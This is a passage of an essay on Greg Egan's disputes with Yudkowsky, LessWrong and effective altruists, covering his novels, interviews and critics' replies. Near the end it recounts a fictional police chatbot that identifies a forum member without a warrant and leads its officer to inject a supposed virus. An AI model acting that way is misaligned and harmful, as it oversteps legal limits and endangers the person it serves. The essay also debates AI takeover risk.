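Yudkowsky also took some vocabulary from Egan. He refers to his AI as "ve", "ver" and "vis", pronouns he says he got from Egan's novel *Distress*. He avoided "it" because it was too often ambiguous, and "he" and "she" because they would have encouraged readers to imagine a human. He also borrows "Introdus", *Diaspora*'s name for the mass move into the polises. These borrowings are certain but minor. His remark about the passage on madness matters more, because he names the exact lines and the subject on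 which they changed his thinking, though he doesn't say what he would have believed otherwise.

### "It all adds up to normality"

LessWrong's members call this sentence from *Quarantine* Egan's law, although very little in the novel is normal. Human brains can collapse quantum possibilities into a single outcome, which is so dangerous to alien life that aliens have walled off the solar system. When people in one city begin to live in many possibilities at once, holograms become real and the sky rains blood. Egan has said that he chose this interpretation of quantum mechanics more because it was entertaining than because it was likely to be true.

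Yudkowsky used the sentence to defend many-worlds, a rival interpretation in which collapse never happens and every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. This disturbed some of his readers, who wondered whether fastening their seat belt meant that another version of them had to leave it undone. In his 2008 post "Living in Many Worlds" he told them to remember Egan's law. If many-worlds is true, it was always true, and seat belts save as many lives as they did before anyone proposed it.

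More generally, a new theory has to account for what people have already observed. However strange relativity may be, it must still predict that a ball dropped in a classroom accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. By Egan's own reasoning, dust theory fails this test. Scientists were applying the principle long before 1992, so Egan mainly contributed a memorable wording.

LessWrong's guide to the phrase extends a weaker form of it to ethics, saying that a moral theory should generally end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies, rather than why you should. This is sensible but limited, because a moral theorist can't check a theory against measurements as a physicist can. The theorist has mostly other people's convictions to go on, and whole societies have thought slavery normal.

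In the LessWrong post *Adding up to normality*, Esar objects that Egan's law is either false or close to empty. On Esar's strict reading, every true sentence of ordinary language must have a counterpart in the new theory that is true in exactly the same circumstances. "The apple is green", for example, might correspond to a sentence about the wavelengths its surface reflects. But ordinary observations can be mistaken. A stick appears to bend when it is put in a glass of water, though according to the correct theory it doesn't.

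Several commenters answered that the theory has to preserve only the fact that the stick *looked* bent. Optics does this by explaining how water refracts light. A theory that implied nobody ever saw a bent-looking stick would be refuted at once. Esar accepted that reply but pointed out that if the law requires theories to preserve only appearances, nobody can use it to show that a theory leaves anything else intact. The dispute had begun when other members told Esar that many-worlds could not possibly conflict with free will, because it all adds up to normality.

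Esar seems right to me about free will, though the law is still useful for testing theories. We can observe how often seat belts save people, so many-worlds has to agree with the observed rate. The belief that our choices are free is an interpretation of what we observe, and a true theory might overturn it.

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), asked in *Egan's Theorem?* (2020) whether the maxim could be made into a theorem. His examples included general relativity, which had to reproduce Newton's gravity wherever Newton's theory was known to work. Such a theorem could help the designers of an advanced AI. The system might understand the world through concepts very unlike ours, and they would want to know whether anything in its model must still correspond to the things they care about, such as people. One commenter doubted that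 the maxim was "a law or a theorem by any means". The commenter wrote that physicists had succeeded with this approach, but that physics and models of free will and consciousness do not reproduce each other. In the commenter's view, the maxim means only that an old model remains usable where it worked well.

### Peer and the table legs

Yudkowsky's most direct argument with Egan concerns Peer, the Copy who edits his own interests. In *Complex Novelty* (2008) Yudkowsky calls the early Egan his favourite science fiction author and *Permutation City* his favourite of the early books, but he finds one passage in it "utterly horrifying". In that passage, Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and he loves each one while it lasts. He had once studied the brain for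 67 years, until he was satisfied that he understood consciousness. Later he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and after that he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved new results of his own.

Although Peer is happy, Yudkowsky objects first to how he became happy. Someone who can make himself love carving could just as easily make himself love noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow in permanent ecstasy, and Yudkowsky thinks none of these is worthy of a human-level mind. Peer also learns nothing from carving that he hadn't learned many thousands of table legs ago. Yudkowsky writes that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

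He then asks whether anyone who lived long enough would be reduced to carving table legs. The worry is real because "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". You learn from solving your first Rubik's Cube that some sequences of moves change only a few pieces and that some positions can't be reached, but you learn much less from the second. Cleverer people learn faster, so they should run out of fun sooner.

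Yudkowsky replies that cleverer minds also have more to learn. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the ideas behind the cube, because it can't understand them. The problems worth a mind's time lie between the trivial and the impossible, and as a mind improves, some problems become too easy while others come within reach. He supposes, pessimistically, that the number of worthwhile problems grows only as the square of a mind's size, so a mind ten times larger would have a hundred times as many. He thinks this would be plenty, but if the larger mind also learned a hundred times faster, it would run out just as soon as the smaller one.

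Yudkowsky finds some support in the busy beaver numbers, which give the longest time a simple computer of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with one to four internal states, they are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. No single program can calculate the whole series, which suggests that larger machines keep doing new things that you couldn't have predicted from any earlier lesson. He admits that the analogy is loose, and that few people would want to spend eternity studying such machines.

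Yudkowsky's readers raised good objections. One didn't think Peer had run out of challenges, since the exoself chooses his vocations at random and table legs happened to follow several harder subjects. Egan's text supports this reading, which weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that Peer had used up everything better, but not his complaint about what Peer does to himself. Another reader couldn't see why solving the *n*th irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving the *n*th table leg. A third noted that Yudkowsky was willing to carve one leg if it taught him something, and asked whether he wouldn't go on to carve four and have a table.

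Peer is also a difficult case for Yudkowsky because of his position in 2001. Peer consented to his exoself, so a Sysop that respected people's choices would let him keep carving. But the 2008 argument is about which lives are worth choosing, a question that consent cannot settle.

Yudkowsky said readers could think of his whole "Fun Theory" series, to which the post belongs, as "my reply to Greg Egan". He had already asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether self-modification was compatible with fun in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page on his website. Egan may have prompted those questions too, since Yudkowsky was recommending *Permutation City* in 2001, but it is the 2008 post that begins with Peer and answers him. In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a comic story, "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover", which combines *Permutation City* with Vinge's fiction.

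### What LessWrong's members remember

Members of LessWrong argued about Egan's influence after he put an unflattering version of their movement into his novel *Zendegi* (2010). One thought that *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably helped inspire the Singularity Institute's founders. Another couldn't see how, having noticed when reading the novels in about 2005 that they contained no artificial intelligence. Someone replied that the founders' ideas about AI and the Singularity came from Vinge, while Egan had shown that the future they were aiming for "can be inhabitable".

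The sceptic overstated the case, since Yatima is a software mind with no human original, which most people would call an AI. But *Diaspora* has no superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in 2001, when he called its characters "far too human". He referred readers to Vinge for the effects of greater-than-human intelligence. The reply to the sceptic therefore fits what Yudkowsky wrote at the time, and is more convincing than the guesses in the same discussion about what the founders might have read.

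One LessWrong member said they had read all of Egan before discovering the site. Another said they first met transhumanist ideas in *Permutation City*, which they called "the mind-altering idea shotgun", and were later disappointed by Egan's opinions on AI and on the people who fear that it could destroy humanity.

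## Egan's criticism of transhumanists and rationalists, and their replies

Egan was arguing with transhumanists in public by April 2008, when the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford asked on his blog whether the word "transhumanism" carried too much baggage. *On the baggage of transhumanism* (Blackford, 2009) quotes Egan's reply that calling yourself a transhumanist was "a useful filter to identify crackpots". Egan conceded that this might be unfair to a tiny proportion of people, and advised them to find another name for their philosophy.

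Blackford thought that he and Egan had very similar worldviews. He calls himself a very conservative transhumanist, if he is one at all, because he thinks using technology to improve human abilities is desirable within limits. He doesn't think this view commits anyone to expecting a Singularity. Egan would probably be a transhumanist by that definition too, but he told Conyers in 2009 that he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become alien to us. He preferred to stress that decent people in every era have wanted much the same things, such as less violence and disease and better lives for their descendants.

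### Ideas good enough for fiction

Egan explained his reasons at more length when Blackford interviewed him for *Aurealis* in 2009. He didn't think transhumanists had misunderstood his books, and said he would disagree with them just as strongly if he had never written a novel on their themes. His main complaint was that many of them had lost track of the difference between science and "SF-grade ideas". A novelist can use any technology that doesn't obviously break the laws of physics, but he thought too many transhumanists assumed that if something they wanted passed the same test, it was practical and perhaps coming soon.

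One of them had emailed Egan to say that it was criminal for any intelligent person not to be working on uploading, since everyone who died before it arrived was a victim of the delay. Egan replied in the interview that he favoured universal immortality as much as anyone, but he thought that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the political upheaval could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park".

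The emailer has a better case than Egan allows. About sixty million people die every year, so a delay of two or three years would mean roughly as many deaths as the wars of the twentieth century caused. Someone who was sure that uploading would save everybody might accept a terrible upheaval to get it sooner. Egan's reply is stronger as an objection to that certainty. He doesn't say how the violence would start, but it could plausibly start if uploads quickly took almost every job, as Hanson forecasts.

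Egan was more scornful of the plan to build a benign superintelligent AI and hand the planet over to it. As he described it, the main argument for the plan was that a malign AI would otherwise enslave us. Both scenarios depended on a seed AI becoming "effectively omnipotent". He granted that this broke no obvious law of physics or logic, but said that people who thought it overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

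Egan accepted that machines could think, and he expected conscious software within his lifetime. The disagreement was about how likely an all-powerful AI was, and his answer to that question is mostly ridicule. He had given a better argument earlier in the interview, while talking about Copernicus and Freud.

### Could any mind understand any other?

Blackford had asked whether science keeps making human beings look less special. Egan thought there was a limit to this, because he believed that every being that has mastered abstract reasoning relies on the same basic general-purpose mental tools. Aliens with a billion years of history might think faster than we do and know far more, but with enough patience and "a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

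Egan's analogy was Turing completeness. A machine that can carry out a few simple operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and choosing its next step based on what it read, can do any calculation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Egan's 1988 Amiga could have done anything his 2008 iMac did, "apart from responding to external events in real time", if he had been willing to swap floppy disks all day.

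A person with a pencil can carry out those operations too, so if an alien's mind is a computation, you could in principle work through it by hand. Suppose one second of its thought takes a million billion steps, which is within the usual range of guesses for a human brain. At one step a second, without sleep, you would finish in about 32 million years, and you might still not understand the thought you had written down. Searle made a similar point with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Functionalists often reply that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. That reply would not help Egan, because the understanding would belong to the alien's mind and not to the person doing the calculation.

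Turing completeness therefore can't prove the universality claim. Egan said only that he suspected "something broadly similar" was true of understanding, which makes it a hypothesis about minds. The way people learn hard subjects gives it some support. Egan pointed out that tensor calculus, the mathematics used in general relativity, has simpler rules than plenty of card games and is difficult mostly because it is unfamiliar. But this is evidence about ideas that humans invented, and it doesn't show whether there are others that no human could follow.

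A LessWrong member objected that an ant's mind is probably Turing complete if ours is. If an ant with unlimited patience and a huge surface for recording things in pheromones talked to a human, the human might not bother to explain much, or might decide that the ant wasn't ready, and would need at least as much patience as the ant. Egan could answer that an ant has never mastered abstract reasoning and so hasn't crossed his threshold. That is fair, but his argument would then depend entirely on the threshold, and he would need some reason to think that there isn't another one above us. In his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), he supplies that reason by inventing a result that no kind of general intelligence is higher than ours except in speed and memory.

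The exception for real time matters even more. A citizen of *Diaspora* thinks about 800 times faster than a flesher, so a month of war would give the citizens some 66 years to plan. Being able to understand the plan eventually would be little help to the fleshers. Another LessWrong member noted that AIs might also copy themselves, coordinate far better than people and match the best human performance in every field. The Industrial Revolution showed that human societies can gain decisive advantages over one another without any difference in their brains. So even someone certain that no mind is deeper than ours would have reason to fear a much faster one.

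According to a LessWrong critic of the 2008 debate, Egan's argument assumed that people could always keep up by using non-conscious software tools. Perhaps they could, but tools able to match a superintelligence would be nearly as powerful as one, and somebody would have to keep control of them.

### A race for godhood

Before the *Aurealis* interview, Egan had already written fiction about the race to build the first superintelligence. In his story *Crystal Nights* (2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff owns a processor far faster than anyone else's and plans to evolve conscious AI inside a simulated world called Sapphire. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation. She objects that evolution works by failure and death, so he would be making sentient creatures suffer on purpose. Daniel says someone worse will do it if he doesn't, and that the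 race is "between Godhood and enslavement".

Julie asks how the mere existence of his project would stop this other person. She also offers a modern version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should believe in God in case he exists. In hers, you suck up to as many transhumanists as possible, in case one of them turns into God.

Daniel answers that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. As with Yudkowsky's Sysop, the outcome then depends on who that is, and Daniel is a poor choice. He starves hundreds of millions of tribes of crab-like creatures, the Phites, to force them to develop language. When he finds that they talk about grief, he makes them immortal, but he also stops them having children and uses software called the Thought Police to suppress their mourning. One of them, Primo, eventually learns who made his world and asks why Daniel didn't wait for a better machine or leave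 the job to his grandchildren.

The story includes a difficult case for the universality claim. The Phites boost their own brains and adopt a new language that Daniel's software can't translate. He hires a dozen more linguists, who make no progress in six months, and his chief programmer suspects that humans have no equivalent for half the concepts. This doesn't contradict what Egan said in 2009, because the boosted Phites can still explain their ideas, in the old language, to those who refuse the boost. But Daniel settles for a simplified version because his rivals are catching up and he thinks he can't wait longer than six months, which is a short time by the standards of the notebook argument.

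### *Zendegi*

*Zendegi* (2010), set mostly in Iran, is more directly about Egan's readers. The LessWrong post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* reproduces the passages that annoyed them. Nate Caplan introduces himself to the scientist Nasim by telling her his IQ is 160 and offering half a million dollars to be the first person she uploads. His blog is called Overpowering Falsehood, an obvious joke about Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which stands in for the Singularity Institute, persuades a billionaire to leave it his fortune in the hope that its AI will make him immortal. After he dies, the project spends five billion dollars and produces "nothing but padded salaries and empty verbiage".

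The serious part of the novel concerns Martin, a dying journalist who wants software that resembles him closely enough to help bring up his son in virtual reality. Nasim tries to build it from scans of his brain, but it would lack most of his memories and all of his freedom. Egan objects that such a partial mind might be able to suffer without being able to live a full life, so anyone who makes software human should make it completely human. He had worried about unnoticed suffering in software since 1998, but here the makers know roughly what they are doing and have a sympathetic reason.

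A review quoted in the LessWrong post calls the satire "a bit feeble". The reviewer thought Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock people accurately. A LessWrong member similarly complained that Caplan is ruthless, rich and never procrastinates, whereas real members of the site struggled to write a few pages a day. The same member found it odd that Egan warned about the moral dangers of brain-like AI while mocking people who had organised because they took such dangers seriously. The member thought a phone call or a visit to a meetup would have shown Egan how much he and they agreed on.

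This is partly right, since Yudkowsky's Sysop was partly meant to stop anyone from creating people in order to torture them. But the Singularity Institute existed mainly to keep a superintelligence from harming people. Egan thought that danger was remote and worried more about how people would treat the software.

### The exchange on Baez's blog

Egan made his sharpest comments on the movement outside his fiction, in 2011, after the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog. Egan accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of inventing probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting them until their projects looked like the best use of anyone's money. He called their attempt to tell rational altruists what to do "just laughable".

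The argument Egan was attacking uses expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose the future could contain 10⁵⁶ people, the figure he later used in "Death and the Gorgon". If your donation has one chance in 10³⁰ of saving that future, it saves 10²⁶ lives on average, far more than any medical charity could. If the chance is one in 10⁶⁰, it saves a ten-thousandth of a life. You couldn't determine from any evidence which chance is right, so the result depends on the number you choose. Baez agreed that this was a very unstable way to make decisions, but he also said that interviewing Yudkowsky had helped him decide to pursue work that used his mathematics rather than conventional environmentalism.

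One LessWrong member replied that the danger wasn't improbable, because people will keep trying to build AI and a one per cent risk each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Another pointed out that the calculation works only if each year's risk is independent. If the one per cent reflects doubt about whether such an AI is possible at all, the risk won't add up over the century in this way.

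Egan's criticism is strong against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the risk is ten per cent. He admitted that the arguments on both sides were appeals to intuition. He concluded that nobody else need follow Yudkowsky's hunches, which is reasonable, but Egan's own judgement of "immensely unlikely" was also a hunch.

When a LessWrong member asked him how he would give away $100,000, Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a tropical medicine project where that sum might have a real effect. If he found none, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières, which he already supported. He did not believe that AI posed an "existential threat". Many effective altruists, who try to work out how their money can do the most good, would disagree with him about AI but choose where to give in the same way.

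### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan targeted them next in his novella *Death and the Gorgon* (2024). It begins when a vault in a disused coal mine collapses, killing a security guard and thawing 107 human heads. The heads belong to customers of a cryonics company, which freezes the dead in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Beth, the local sheriff, finds that some customers won their places in a lottery run by a charity called Optimized Giving. The charity turns out to be recruiting terminally ill people to commit murders in exchange for a place in the vault.

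Gary, Beth's husband, gives the novella's best argument against cryonics. He would accept it if he had a decent chance of waking up as himself, even as software, but he thinks freezing destroys too much of the brain. When the company says that future software will fill in the gaps, Gary answers that you can't autocorrect a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography, and that the result would only be someone a bit like him. Egan made the same complaint to Blackford in 2009, and Gary applies it to a particular product. He doesn't object to living longer, but he doesn't believe the technology will work. To answer him, a believer would have to show that enough of the information survives.

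Beth's own argument is about the very distant future. A professor tells her that Optimized Giving considers any delay in colonising the galaxy equivalent to murdering the people who will now never exist. Beth remembers deciding as a small child that she could beat the speed of light by whirling a long enough rope around her head. Within weeks she had seen for herself that nobody could control a rope a million miles long, years before a physics teacher explained why the idea was impossible in principle. She thinks people who believe they can control how much happiness there will be over the next trillion years are making the same mistake.

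The most detailed reply is Zack M. Davis's *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*. Davis says he can't credibly deny belonging to the subculture Egan is satirising. He concedes that effective altruists tend not to regard climate change as a threat to humanity's existence, and that the professor's remark about delay is a slightly unkind summary of a real paper by Bostrom. The murders are invented, but Davis reads them as a comment on a real willingness to let ends justify means. Effective altruist organisations took money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange proved to be an enormous fraud. Most recipients didn't know about the fraud, just as most members of Optimized Giving presumably don't know about the murders. Davis also accepts the point Egan makes with the rope, that a charity's claim to affect the far future is surprising and that enormous stakes don't make it true.

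Davis objects that Egan mostly dismisses the movement's ideas without answering them. The narrator describes a bright teenager called Anna, who loses her scepticism on forums where people worry about superintelligent AI, simulated universes and hostile aliens. The narrator calls these worries stale science fiction, but Davis points out that an idea can appear in science fiction and still be true. He thinks Bostrom's simulation argument and Hanson's work on expanding alien civilisations are reasonable, and that if he has been fooled, he won't learn how from mockery. In a footnote he concedes that a story may be the wrong place for long counterarguments.

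Davis is most puzzled by the ending, where Beth mocks "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent" ("they" being computers). Egan's own software characters carry out engineering on an astronomical scale, and the citizens of *Diaspora* could surely have wiped out the fleshers if they had wanted to. Davis adds that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the philosophers Chalmers and Dennett all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures make it hard to dismiss belief in that risk as cultish, though they don't prove that the risk is real.

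A LessWrong reader suggested a more generous reading, that Beth doubts only that anyone alive now can influence these dangers. That doubt is a good answer to someone planning for the next trillion years, but it is much less convincing about AI, because companies are building the systems now and can decide how to train them and whether to release them.

### Chatbots

In the novella, Egan also makes fun of people who think chatbots are their friends. Beth's deputy, Ken, is devoted to Sherlock, a police chatbot that writes a rap song about how the two would take a bullet for each other. Sherlock works out a forum member's real name from her old posts, which the police shouldn't do without a warrant, and Ken can't believe it would break the law. Beth replies that it may have read all the statutes without knowing what they mean.

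Later Ken goes undercover as a dying member of the movement, and Sherlock tells him what such a man would say. Someone from Optimized Giving tests his loyalty by handing him a supposedly deadly virus. Sherlock predicts that the man would think it over and then inject himself, so Ken does. Davis considers this a fairly realistic failure for a language model about as capable as GPT-4, which might continue the role without keeping track of what would happen to Ken. Another reader thought that a good model would warn an undercover officer who asked for advice, but might well say "inject the virus" if he asked only what the cultist would do. On either reading, Ken wrongly treats Sherlock's prediction as a friend's advice.

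Egan has been less perceptive about what AI would be able to do. By 2016, annoyed that Google kept labelling photographs of other men as him, he had called it laughable that the company would ever use its "AI" to make sense of information on the web. Google's models now do this routinely. Davis, who defended Egan against the charge of being a crank, agreed that the prediction had proved wrong.

Egan doesn't seem worried about losing his rationalist readers. When someone on Twitter was amused that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, he replied that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones" from before "the cult" existed for him to mock. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, last revised in April 2026, he asks people not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" for feedback or endorsement. A writer might make that request whatever he thought of the models' abilities, so we can't infer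 from it whether the past two years have changed Egan's mind about self-improving AI.
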